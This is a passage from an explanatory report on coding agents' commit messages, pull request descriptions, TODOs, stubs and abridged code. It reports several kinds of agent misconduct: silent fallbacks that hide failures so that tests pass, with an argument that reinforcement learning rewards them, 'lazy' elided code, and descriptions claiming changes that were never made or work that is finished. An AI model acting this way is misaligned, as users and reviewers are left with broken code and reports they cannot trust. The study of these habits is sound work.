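Horikawa and colleagues also trained programs to detect agent commits after removing the signatures. They measured success by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Random guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would achieve 1.

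The main detector reached an AUC of 0.786 for Claude Code. The researchers also paired each Claude Code commit with a human commit of similar size, in the same programming language and from the same repository and month. On these pairs, the AUC was 0.543, barely better than chance.

"Size" here includes message length as well as the number of changed lines and files. The researchers matched commits by range, so a 40-word message could be paired with a 12-word one but not a 5-word one. Matching therefore removes most of the difference that the detector relied on, and the fall in AUC doesn't separate the effect of the message from that of the code. Other tests suggest that the message mattered more. Removing all message features lowered the AUC for all agents together from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of features hardly changed it.

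The main detector uses 32 numerical features, such as counts and proportions, but not the words themselves. A second detector that does use the words scored 0.860 for Claude Code on all commits and 0.600 on the matched pairs. Claude Code seems to have some favourite words, but a far less distinctive style than you would expect from its word count.

That vocabulary isn't shared by all agents. When the researchers trained the word-based detector without any Claude Code commits, it recognised them with an AUC of only 0.524. The detector also became less effective over time. The AUC of a version trained on June 2025 fell from 0.733 in July 2025 to 0.631 in August 2026, while a version trained on all the months up to July 2026 reached 0.801. The detector should have transferred better between agents if they had all simply absorbed the same phrases from the same human record. The results are consistent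 with each developer's training or product shaping its agent's wording, and with that wording changing in new releases, though changes in the agents' tasks could also contribute.

Individual commits are still hard to identify. Only 5.9% of the tested commits carried an agent label, or 59 in every 1,000. At its chosen threshold, the best detector would flag about 88 of those 1,000, of which 29 would have the label and 59 would not. Some of the unlabeled ones may also be an agent's work, but the data can't show how many.

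### Human messages since 2020

People's messages have also grown longer, with the median rising from 7 words to 8 and then to 9 across the three periods. Use of conventional prefixes rose even more consistently across repositories than length did. Messages began to lengthen between the first two periods, before the agents in the study were available, although people could already use code-completion tools and chatbots in the second period.

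Unsigned AI text in the human group is one possible cause. People may also have adopted the style of the messages they see, or projects may have tightened their rules. Tighter rules would explain the prefixes well. The contributors have changed too. Whatever the cause, human and agent commit messages have become more alike. A detector trained against human commits from the second period reached an AUC of 0.841, while one trained against human commits from the third reached 0.792.

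Comparing today's agents with the people of 2020 would therefore attribute to agents some changes that people made too. This error would not alter the main result for Claude Code, since an increase of two words is small compared with a gap of 63. But a model trained on recent "human" messages would learn from text that is slightly longer and more uniform in format.

### Lines that Copilot adds

Some of the text in Copilot's messages comes from its workflow. Many contain the line "Initial plan", and in one sample 85% of Copilot's messages had a co-author line, compared with 6% of human messages. When Horikawa and colleagues left both kinds of line in, the word-based detector's AUC for Copilot on matched pairs rose from 0.737 to 0.907.

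The frequency of these lines also changes within months. "Initial plan" appeared in 26.3% of Copilot's messages in February 2026 and 8.8% in April, then recovered. Bulleted lists from squashed pull requests also became less common and then recovered. The AUC of a detector trained on data from June 2025 fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August without retraining. Horikawa and colleagues suggest the change in templates as one possible explanation. A habit that rises and falls this quickly is more likely to come from the product, or from how projects merge its work, than from old commits in the training data.

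### Do the longer messages explain more?

A message of 73 words can still leave out the reason for a change. To measure this at scale, researchers use C-Good, a classifier that Tian and colleagues trained on their labelled messages. It separates messages that state both what changed and why from those that lack at least one. Its only input is the message, so it can't verify the stated reason. *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a later version that also uses linked issues and pull requests, but the studies of agents below use the original.

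*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) applied the classifier to 2,823 commit messages from 675 security-related pull requests in AIDev. The classifier rated 70.4% of the messages high quality. The researchers checked 339 messages by hand and agreed with the classifier on 93.2%. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the same classifier on AIDev's subset of popular repositories and averaged the results over ten types of task.

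| Agent | Good messages, security (Rabbi and colleagues) | Good messages, all tasks (Rahman and colleagues) | Pull requests merged, all tasks (Rahman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69% | 68% | 66% |
| Cursor | 68% | 63% | 67% |
| Devin | 79.5% | 57% | 55% |
| Copilot | 71.5% | 41% | 45% |
| Codex | 31% | 32% | 83% |

Copilot's share is 30 points higher in the security study. One reason may be that Rabbi and colleagues found their pull requests by searching for words such as "vulnerability" and "crash", which tend to appear when someone explains why a change is needed. Quoting one quality score for an agent without naming the task can therefore be misleading.

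Message quality also varied by type of task in Rahman and colleagues' study. Codex wrote good messages for 65% of documentation commits and 19% of feature commits. The labelling rules may explain some of this difference, since Tian and colleagues considered the reason for many text edits obvious and didn't require messages to state it. Some of Claude Code's scores are based on very few examples, such as a perfect score on three pull requests about performance.

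These numbers are hard to compare with the 56% that Tian and colleagues found for people, because that figure comes from five Java projects and an earlier period. Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared the two groups directly in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, using AIDev, and found that agents' commit messages match the code slightly better, with a similarity score of 0.72 against 0.68 for people's. That test measures how well a message describes what changed more than how well it explains why. Agents probably write better messages than the specialised generators did, since human raters gave high marks to only 17% of the messages from a newer generator described in *Brevity is the Soul of Wit* (2025), but the raters and the classifier used different standards.

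Good messages did not bring higher acceptance. In the security study, 45.6% of the high-quality messages belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the low-quality ones. Most of this gap comes from Codex, which wrote many poor messages but had most of its work accepted, and Devin, which wrote many good ones but had much of its work rejected. Without those two agents, the shares are 47.9% and 49.8%. Message quality therefore seems to have little effect on whether reviewers accept a pull request.

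Training corpora such as Clean-PR keep only pull requests that maintainers merged or approved. Filtering Rabbi and colleagues' security data for acceptance would lower the share of good messages from 70.4% to 65.2%. A developer who wants a model to explain its changes would therefore have to select for explanations directly.

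## Pull request descriptions: length and formatting compared

Several coding agents write much longer pull request descriptions than people do. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a description that Devin wrote for a fix to Cal.com, an open-source scheduling program. The first section explains that a function took about 6 seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. The description then lists three numbered changes under the solution and reports a new performance test and an 85-fold speed-up under testing. It ends with a link to Devin's session and the name of the person who requested the work.

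People usually describe a pull request in a few sentences. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* compares 567 pull requests by Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had written without it, in the same 157 repositories. The median description had 355 words for Claude Code and 56 for the developers, a roughly sixfold difference. Claude Code's pull requests also added more code, but only twice as much, with a median of 48 lines against 24.

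Matching authors and repositories matters here because agents and people tend to work on different things. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, sampled GitHub more broadly and found a median change of 376 lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people. Agents' pull requests also went more often to repositories with no stars.

The 355-word figure has its own bias. The researchers found Claude Code's pull requests by searching descriptions for the line "Generated with Claude Code", so they missed any that a developer had rewritten without it. They also collected the pull requests between February and April 2025, in the product's first weeks.

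### Length and formatting by agent

Some agents write much shorter descriptions than others. In Qi and colleagues' study of 1,262 fixes for slow or wasteful code, the median description had 39 words for Codex and 393 for Copilot. Ghaleb found that description length distinguished the five agents in AIDev better than any other behavioural feature.

Human descriptions vary too. *PR4Code* (Donato, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,339 pull requests from Java and Python repositories with more than 500 stars. The median description is 577 characters long in the Java projects and 669 in the Python ones, or roughly 100 words, and over half of the descriptions contain checklists. The dataset includes only pull requests with at least 100 characters of title and description, so these numbers are high for human work in general.

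*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) counted headings, list items, code blocks, emoji and polite phrases in the agent pull requests from AIDev's popular repositories.

| Author | Median length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 355 words (*On the Use of Agentic Coding*) | Frequent emoji |
| Copilot | 393 words (Qi and colleagues) | Frequent code blocks; 84% link the issue they resolve |
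| Devin | 250–400 words (Qi and colleagues) | 93% carry a note that Devin wrote them |
| Cursor | — | Mostly plain text with few bullets; many polite phrases |
| Codex | 39 words (Qi and colleagues) | Many headings and lists for its length; 82% carry a note that Codex wrote them |
| People, same repositories as Claude Code | 56 words (*On the Use of Agentic Coding*) | — |
| People, popular projects | 577–669 characters (Donato and colleagues) | Checklists in over half |

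Watanabe and colleagues counted headings and lists per 1,000 characters and concluded that Codex is the only agent that often uses them. This measure favours short descriptions. A 250-character description with two headings scores 8, while a 2,500-character one with six scores 2.4. The longer descriptions of Copilot and Devin may therefore contain at least as many headings as Codex's.

Some of the formatting reflects how people use each product. Copilot links issues so often partly because people commonly start it by assigning it an issue. In Popescu and colleagues' broader sample, about half of Copilot's pull requests had a linked issue, compared with about 8% of those written by people.

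The human baseline also contains some text by language models. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024) describes an early GitHub feature that let developers put a tag such as "copilot:all" in a description for GPT-4 to replace with text, so a pull request with entirely human code could have a description written partly by a model. Ghaleb read the 40 "human" pull requests that his classifier rated most agent-like. Fourteen disclosed the use of AI, and 30 combined a structured template with the standard prefixes that agents favour. Donato and colleagues collected pull requests from after October 2023 and describe no filter for AI authorship, so some of their checklists may also come from agents.

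### How reviewers respond

Reviewers respond differently to the five agents' pull requests, but not necessarily because of the descriptions. Watanabe and colleagues analysed 28,961 human comments and reviews. Copilot received the most comments per pull request, Claude Code the longest and most positive ones, and Cursor the largest share of negative ones. Only the number of comments differed much between agents; the differences in tone were small, and those in length were negligible. Copilot's high count may reflect its design, since people use review comments to ask it for further edits.

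The researchers also report that reviewers respond faster to more structured descriptions. With only five agents, this result depends heavily on Codex, whose descriptions have the densest headings and lists. The median time to a decision was 0.02 hours, about a minute, for Codex's pull requests and 13 hours for Copilot's. A minute gives reviewers little time to benefit from good headings, so a likelier reason for the speed is that many Codex users approve their own agent's work. In Qi and colleagues' sample, the person running Codex had merged the fix in 81% of the merged cases, whereas Copilot's fixes always needed someone else to merge them, as far as the records show.

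As with the quality of commit messages, the overall link between description length and acceptance came from the mix of agents, because Codex combines short descriptions with a high merge rate. Across all agents, the median description had 97 words for merged performance fixes and 271 for rejected ones. When Qi and colleagues compared merged and rejected fixes by the same agent, the difference disappeared for Codex, Copilot and Devin, so the overall gap doesn't show that reviewers dislike long descriptions.

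Reviewers therefore don't seem to favour either style. A company that trained a new model on merged agent pull requests would still shift it towards short descriptions, because more of the examples would come from Codex.

The early Copilot feature had a different result. Qi and colleagues cite a study in which 18,256 pull requests with Copilot-written descriptions were reviewed faster and merged more often. However, developers chose when to use the feature and may have used it on changes that were easier to accept.

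### Do agents summarise their work worse than people?

Pham and Ghaleb tested content instead of style, using AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones. After removing non-English text, they drew random samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests and applied three measures.

To compare a description with its commit messages, they used a model that turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists $a$ and $b$:

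$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the texts diverge. The median was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people.

The embedding model compares prose, so to compare commit messages with code, Pham and Ghaleb had a second model write a message from each code change, then measured how similar the real message was to it. Agents' commit messages scored slightly higher on this measure, 0.72 against 0.68. The score also depends on how accurately the second model described the change.

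The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the commit messages out of 10. The median score was 4 for agents' messages and 2 for people's. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may be biased towards text by other language models.

All these gaps are statistically significant because the samples are large, but they are small. Pham and Ghaleb report an effect size, $\varepsilon^2$, which is roughly the share of the variation in ranked scores that the type of author accounts for. It was about 0.04 for descriptions and 0.12 for the match between messages and code. Most of the variation is therefore within each group rather than between agents and people.

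Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents struggle to combine several commits into a coherent summary. But they also found that the median agent pull request has only one commit, so there is usually nothing to combine. Similarity may instead fall when a description includes things the commit message leaves out, such as a test plan. If the calendar fix used "Add default end time" as both its commit message and its description, the two would match perfectly, and adding a useful explanation to the description would lower the similarity.

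The data don't clearly support this alternative either. Among agents' pull requests, descriptions of 80 words or more were more likely to score 0.9 or above. But Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of those pull requests, so the result may mostly reflect how much very short descriptions leave out, and may be weak evidence about 400-word descriptions.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions consistently match the code well in meaning. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches, including claims of changes the agent never made, in 1.7% of agent pull requests.

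### The argument against frequency imitation

The argument about Claude Code's commit messages also applies to its pull request descriptions. Their median length is 355 words, compared with 56 for descriptions written by people, so Claude Code is not just reproducing the usual human length.

The argument doesn't apply to Codex, whose median of 39 words is close to human length. The models behind Codex and Copilot probably learned from many of the same public pull requests, yet their median description lengths differ tenfold on the same kind of task. Most of that gap must come from something other than the human writing they both learned from.

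Agents are less likely to see examples they can imitate for pull request descriptions than for commit messages. An agent can list a project's old commits with one command, but GitHub stores pull request descriptions outside the code history, so an agent sees them only if it fetches them. Without examples, it falls back on a default style. A long default could plausibly come from four sources.

One possible explanation is that a model asked for a good description may imitate projects that write good ones, rather than the average project. This could explain the checklists, which are common in Donato and colleagues' data. It explains the length less well, because even in those popular projects the median is only about 100 words, so the model would have to imitate an unusually wordy minority.

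Model developers may also have filtered their training data to favour fuller text, but known filters have too little effect to explain the length of the models' descriptions. Even after Clean-PR's length rules are applied, the average description has only about 60 words. A model developer could filter much more strictly, but would have to discard most human descriptions to bring the median near 355 words.

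Post-training is a stronger candidate, because it can make a rare style common. In one standard form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If $p(y)$ is the earlier probability of a description $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If 10% of a model's descriptions are long and graders prefer long ones by a margin of $4\beta$, post-training raises the odds of a long description from 1:9 to about 6:1, so 86% are now long. The headings and checklists could still come from human projects, with post-training changing only how often they appear.

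This shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it did. The mechanism would also have to explain why Codex's descriptions are shorter. OpenAI's graders may have preferred shorter text, or its product may have needed it.

The last candidate is a template or instruction in the product. Several agents clearly add fixed text. Ghaleb lists a "Link to Devin run" heading, a hidden comment that marks the start of Copilot's usage tips, and Claude Code's signature line. When he removed such text and the agents' names, his classifier's F1 score for identifying the agent from its descriptions and commit messages fell only from 0.973 to 0.947. Pasted text is therefore a small part of each agent's style. But an instruction to include a summary and a test plan would affect every description without leaving a fixed phrase to remove, so Ghaleb's result doesn't rule out product instructions.

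Projects can also give agents instructions in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, which *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveys. Apparently, of the projects with rules for pull request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence of checking, and 24.2% require the agent to complete the project's template. Only 9.3% ask for brevity or the removal of clutter. An agent may therefore include a test plan because a maintainer asked for one.

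However, a project's rules apply to any agent that reads them, and each agent's style largely persists from project to project. Ghaleb's classifier still had an F1 score of 0.900 on repositories outside its training data. Post-training and product instructions explain this better than imitation of the surrounding project does.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A fair test would give each system the same finished code changes and ask only for a description, which would remove the differences in task and size that complicate the GitHub data.

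Researchers could test whether product instructions affect the length of descriptions by running the same model in two products and once without any product instructions. If the model wrote 400 words in one product and 40 in the other, the products would be responsible. If it wrote 400 words all three times, the cause would be its training.

The next step would be to compare a base model with its post-trained version, which is possible with open families such as Olmo 3. Researchers would show the base model a code change laid out like a GitHub page and let it continue with the description. If the base model's descriptions were about as long as people's and the post-trained version's were much longer, post-training would be the cause of the extra length.

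If the base model already wrote long descriptions, the cause would be in its training text, and the researchers could look for it by varying the project shown on the page. A model that imitates well-documented projects should write more for a popular, thoroughly documented project than for a neglected one. If filtering had removed most short descriptions from the training data, the model should write long descriptions for both.

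For closed models, outsiders could combine release dates with the product instructions that Paixão and colleagues captured. If pull request descriptions on GitHub changed length just after a release that rewrote those instructions but kept the same model, the product would be the likely cause. A change that came with a new model under the same instructions would suggest that training was the cause.

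## TODO notes, stubs and abridged code

Agents often write far longer descriptions of a change than people do, but users have long complained that models write too little of the code itself. They call the result "lazy" or "placeholder" code. These terms cover several kinds of missing code, which probably have different causes.

### Four kinds of missing code

A TODO comment marks a known gap in code that otherwise works. The calendar fix might contain one:

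```python
def end_time(event):
    # TODO: handle time zones
    return event.end or event.start + timedelta(hours=1)
```

A *stub* is a function with a name and no real content. Programmers often write stubs while planning a program and fill them in later.

```python
def end_time(event):
    pass
```

In Python, a stub containing only `pass` does nothing and returns an empty value, so the program carries on. A stub that raises a "not implemented" error is safer, because the program stops as soon as something calls it.

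*Elided* code is code that the writer has replaced with a comment, expecting the reader to know the missing part or copy it from an older version.

```python
def parse_event(text):
    # ... rest of code here ...
    event.end = end_time(event)
```

Abridged code is a sensible way to show a colleague a change to a parser. But if a tool saves the abridged text over the original file, most of the parser is lost.

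A *silent fallback* substitutes something else when the real code fails, without telling anyone.

```python
def load_events(url):
    try:
        return parse(download(url))
    except Exception:
        return [Event("Team meeting")]
```

If the download fails, the user sees a meeting that doesn't exist. A search for TODO comments would not flag this function. An agent's reporting such work as finished is a separate habit.

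Researchers disagree about what counts as a stub. The rubric in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) treats a function that returns a constant as incomplete only if it also contains a placeholder comment or similar wording, since returning a constant may be all the function needs to do. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, count any function that only returns a constant as a stub. For example, a function that returns the library's version number would be finished code under the rubric but a stub in *Décalage*.

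### What people leave in their code

Self-admitted technical debt makes up a small share of human code comments. *Automatic Identification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt from Four Different Sources* (2022) puts it at 5.2%. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, cite an earlier figure of 1.86%. Islam et al. (2025), in *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code*, read 50,000 comments from the test code of 1,000 Java projects and found 615 cases, or 1.2%. These studies cover different code and use different methods, so a model's rate would mean little without a human rate measured the same way.

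Developers also admit technical debt in issues and pull requests. The 2022 study found the highest rate of admissions, 15.0%, in pull requests. It identified about 510,000 admissions in code comments and almost 900,000 in issues and pull requests combined. Training on review threads therefore exposes a model to many more admissions of unfinished work than training on code alone.

According to *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025), an early study by Potdar and Shihab found that experienced developers often write these comments, whether or not a release is near. Inexperience and deadlines therefore don't fully explain them.

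Wang, Gao and colleagues labelled 2,863 TODO comments from popular Java projects for *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2024) and judged 46.7% to be low quality. A good TODO either names a specific task that someone can act on or describes a problem clearly enough for a reader to work out the task. "TODO: do something else with this anyway" fails, and so does a bare link to an issue, because the issue may move or disappear. "TODO: handle time zones" is borderline, since a reader can't tell whether the library should convert the times or just store the zone.

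Developers removed TODOs an average of 166 days after adding them. This average excludes TODOs that are still in the code, so the typical TODO probably lasts longer. Developers also delete some TODOs in a clean-up without doing the work.

Stack Overflow answers often leave code out for a different reason. Someone who asks why a parser crashes needs only the two or three lines that fix it, and the whole file would be harder to read. These abridged answers are hard to count automatically, because a compiler can detect that a snippet lacks its imports or surrounding class, but not whether the author left them out on purpose. The StarCoder2 filter described earlier removes answers that don't match their questions, so it would keep a good answer that consists mostly of "...".

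### Rates in model and agent output

Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, in *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (2026), sorted the TODO comments that agents write into 34 topics. Agents mostly admitted to unfinished requirements and weak design. Many of the topics overlapped with those in people's comments, but some were specific to agents, including dependency management and how to interpret the developer's request. The topics don't show how often agents write TODOs. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) is a much larger study, with 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 repositories, but it covers technical debt in general, not only debt admitted in comments.

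Even a good count of agents' TODOs could mislead, because of product instructions such as Claude Code's ban on unrequested comments. A model that obeys such a ban will write few TODOs, but it may leave just as many gaps in its code without marking them.

Al Mujahid and Imran counted comments about AI, not unfinished code by models, as their title might suggest. They searched public Python and JavaScript files for comments that mention a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and found 6,540 different ones. Of these, 81 also admitted technical debt. Most were clearly written by developers about code they got from a model, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". In 22 of the 81, the developer blamed the AI code for a problem. In 34, the developer was only unsure whether the code worked, and in 19 the AI had helped to reduce existing debt.

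The 81 comments can't be turned into a rate for AI code, because most AI code probably carries no comment about its origin. It also isn't always clear who wrote the TODO. For example, a function labelled "TODO created by Gemini" only prints "TODO implement me". Al Mujahid and Imran read it as a developer's note, but Gemini may have written the "implement me" line itself.

Mahmud and colleagues measured stubs directly, though only in small models. They had four code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from 166 sections of software requirements. More than a quarter of the 5,145 functions were stubs by the broad definition given earlier. Telling the models to write secure and robust code did not clearly change this share. In two rounds of repair, the models were given the compiler's errors and tried missing functions again. This filled many of the stubs, but more than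 80% of the sections were still unusable.

These stubs may show lack of ability more than habit, since a model that can't work out how to implement a requirement has little to put in the function. The result is almost no evidence of how the agents of 2026 work, because they are far more capable and can read the surrounding project.

Goedecke's *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* describes the habit of adding silent fallbacks in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He asked Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic, which is a job for a clustering algorithm. In such cases, he writes, an agent will usually add a simpler method, such as sorting the pages alphabetically, in case the algorithm fails. A user who tests the program may be testing the alphabetical version without knowing it.

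Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, tried to measure this kind of failure. He wrote a scanner for code that hides its own errors and ran it on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The agents' files averaged 0.435 severe findings per file, compared with 0.242 for the human files. The difference came mainly from exceptions, the errors a program raises when an operation fails.

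| Pattern in the code | Agent files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Catches exceptions and suppresses them | 263 | 185 |
| Scatters fallbacks through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Presents degraded output without a warning | 43 | 45 |
| Returns an empty value that could mean failure or absence | 30 | 32 |
| Runs background tasks without supervision | 80 | 96 |

The fallback row seems to contradict Goedecke, but the scanner identifies fallbacks by a rough rule and may miss the kind he describes. A fallback inside an exception handler could also fall under the first row. Judging by the human numbers, people suppress exceptions often enough for a model to learn the habit from their code.

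Parris designed the scanner around his own theory of why models hide errors, and he didn't match the files by type of software, though a web server that must keep running has more reason to catch every exception than a small command-line tool does. In his earlier comparison of 300 files per group, Python code by agents and by people had about the same rate of severe findings, but in the larger one the agents' rate was more than twice as high. The human rate barely changed, while the agents' rose from 0.11 to 0.293 per file, so the size of the gap seems to depend on which agent files he sampled.

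*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that tests missed 81% of the lines that agents added in Python error-handling blocks. The share for Java was 86%, but that sample had only 43 lines. A fallback in such a block can stay in a project for a long time before anyone sees what it returns.

### "Lazy" GPT-4 Turbo

The best-known complaints about omitted code concern GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released as a preview in November 2023. Users found that it left out code they needed and wrote comments such as "implement method here". In a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*, one user describes giving up on a team licence because it would have meant using the Turbo models.

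*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the documentation of Aider, an open-source program for editing code with a language model, describes a test for this behaviour. The test has 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. Each asks the model to turn a long method into a separate function outside its class. The code already exists, so the model mainly has to copy it. The test checks that the new function is about as long as the old method, which it won't be if the model has replaced the body with a comment.

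Aider ran the tasks with two edit formats. In its existing format, the model wrote a block with the lines to find and the lines to replace them with. The new format was based on the *unified diff*, which the version-control program git uses to show changes:

```diff
-    return event.end
+    return end_time(event)
```

In the new format, a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign marks a line to add. With this format, GPT-4 Turbo passed 61% of tasks, up from 20%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4.

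Aider used the same model on the same tasks, so differences in training can't explain the drop. The amount of text can't easily explain it either, because Aider treats each piece of a diff as a search and replacement, and the model has to write out the old and new code in both formats. The kind of document did change. Aider suggests that a model writing a diff behaves as if a program will read it, and programs that apply diffs are rigid, but "include original method body" is a reasonable instruction in a message to a person.

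Contextual imitation fits this result well. Diffs on GitHub contain every changed line, whereas people often abridge code in forum answers. A model that has learned both conventions could follow whichever one matches the requested format. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo learned them from those sources, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data.

The rise from 20% to 61% also overstates the effect on laziness. About 36 more tasks passed, but only 8 fewer contained lazy comments. Most of the gain must have come from avoiding other failures, such as edits that didn't fit the file. Aider had also told the model to rewrite whole blocks of code when using diffs and had made its program more tolerant of small mistakes, so the format wasn't the only change.

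The score fell with both formats when Aider tried an emotional appeal, a prompt saying the user was blind, had no hands and would pay a $2,000 tip.

OpenAI tried to correct GPT-4 Turbo's laziness with a new preview meant to complete tasks more thoroughly. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the preview scored higher than its predecessor with the old format but lower with unified diffs. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports a score of 34% for the April model, the worst laziness result of the Turbo models.

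There doesn't seem to be a comparable score for the agents of 2026. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on technical debt in AI-assisted development for *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* and found no standard benchmark for such debt. Abridged code is probably much rarer now, because agents edit files directly. They usually send only the lines that change, so there is less to abridge. A line reading "rest of code here" would also end up in the file and often break a test. OpenAI has also trained later models, starting with GPT-4.1, to write edits in a patch format. Recent complaints such as Goedecke's are about code that runs when it shouldn't.

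### Weighing the causes

Human code is the obvious source of the TODO comment's form, since a model could hardly have arrived at "TODO", a colon and a short task without having seen it. The overlap in topics between agents' TODOs and people's also suggests this source. But frequency imitation is a claim about rates, and nobody can test it until someone counts agents' TODOs per comment or per line and compares them with a human baseline from similar projects. A model may also leave more stubs in a project that is full of them, much as bugs in a prompt can lead to worse code.

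The best-supported explanation for elided code is that models imitate forum answers and chat replies, given the effect of the edit format, but this doesn't explain everything. With unified diffs, the older GPT-4 model from June 2023 improved by a similar amount, from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the tasks were too large for it to read. It therefore passed 82% of the tasks that fit. Smaller files are easier, so the 82% can't be compared directly with GPT-4 Turbo's 61% on all the tasks. But it is consistent with users' impression that Turbo was lazier than its predecessor, and a difference between two models using the same format would have to come from the models themselves.

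Limits on output length could be part of that difference. On aider's older set of 133 short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on only two or three, the ones with the most code. A hard limit is an unlikely cause, since it would cut the text off mid-line, and these models ended with a tidy comment. A learned preference for short replies is more plausible. Graders in post-training may have favoured concise answers, and the model may have applied the same preference to tasks where the user needed every line. The short exercises can't show whether length was the cause, because the lazy cases also involved restructuring existing code, where a person would abridge too.

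Rewards for code that merely runs are a poor explanation for elided code and empty stubs, which tend to fail tests. They could explain silent fallbacks. Suppose an agent's main method passes the tests with probability $p$, and a fallback passes in a fraction $q$ of the cases where the main method fails. With the fallback, the chance of success becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,q.$$

If $p$ is 0.7 and $q$ is 0.2, success rises from 70% to 76%. Unless a test checks that the program reports its failures, the fallback carries no penalty, and reinforcement learning will favour it. The training that removed "rest of code here" could also have encouraged invented meetings in this way.

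Goedecke guesses that reinforcement learning causes the habit of writing fallback code. Parris makes a similar argument about human graders, who may mark down a program that crashes more than one that returns a wrong answer. Neither has tested the explanation. Goedecke allows that a hidden product instruction could be responsible, and he mentions users who claim to have stopped the habit by repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times. If this works, instructions can override the habit, but it could still come from reinforcement learning, human grading or a hidden instruction.

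Parris proposes comparing a base model with a version trained on human feedback on the same programming tasks. To test Goedecke's account as well, researchers would need a third model, trained with rewards from automated tests. They would also have to make the main method fail on purpose, because a silent fallback looks like working code until that method fails.

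## "Works for me" closures and premature claims of completion

An agent that leaves a stub or a fallback in its code may still tell the user that the work is finished. People seem to do something similar in bug trackers. In the calendar example, the maintainer saw no crash on her own machine and could have closed the issue with "works for me" while the bug was still there. A model trained on thousands of such threads might learn to declare problems solved too early. This could explain agents' false claims only if such closures were wrong fairly often and the agents' claims resembled them.

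### How people close bugs they can't reproduce

Many trackers have a formal label for these closures. In Bugzilla, which Firefox and Eclipse developers use, the label is WORKSFORME. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) defines a non-reproducible bug as one that developers tried and failed to reproduce from the report, and couldn't explain by reading the code.

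A study of 188,319 bug reports from five open-source projects and one company, excluding duplicates and invalid reports, found that developers had marked 32,124 (17%) as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. These reports stayed active about three months longer than other reports and drew about as many comments, so developers didn't simply dismiss them.

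The researchers then read 1,643 of the reports to find out why nobody could reproduce the bug.

| Reason | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Work on another bug had already fixed it | 45% |
| The reporter had different settings, software or hardware | 24% |
| The report gave too little information | 14% |
| People disagreed about what the software should do | 12% |
| The bug appeared only some of the time | 3% |
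| Other | 2% |

The calendar case, in which the maintainer's machine differs from the user's, would be one of the 24%. In the largest group, the reporter had seen a real bug, but it was gone by the time a developer looked. Closing those reports was correct, even if "already fixed" would have been a better label.

In a newer study, *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce*, Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio (2022) found a smaller share of bugs that developers had already solved. They read 576 WORKSFORME reports from Firefox and Eclipse and classed about 27% to 31% as duplicates of earlier bugs. The 13 professional developers they asked about such reports said they explain why they are closing a duplicate or a false alarm, and look for more information when a report is incomplete or the bug is complex. Developers don't always handle incomplete reports this well. One Eclipse user reported that the program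 was removing documents from a project's build path, but gave no steps to reproduce the problem. The developers marked the report WORKSFORME and never fixed the bug.

Developers rarely reverse these closures. In the 2014 data, they later marked 3% of the non-reproducible reports as fixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues examined 120 of these, 20 from each tracker, and found that 66% had led to a change in the code. So there is good evidence that about 2% of all non-reproducible reports were closed while the bug was still there. The true error rate is probably higher, because a wrongly closed report that nobody revisits looks the same as a correctly closed one. At the company, whose own testers filed some of the reports, 17% ended up fixed, compared with 1% for Firefox. Persistent reporters may account for part of that difference.

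### What developers object to

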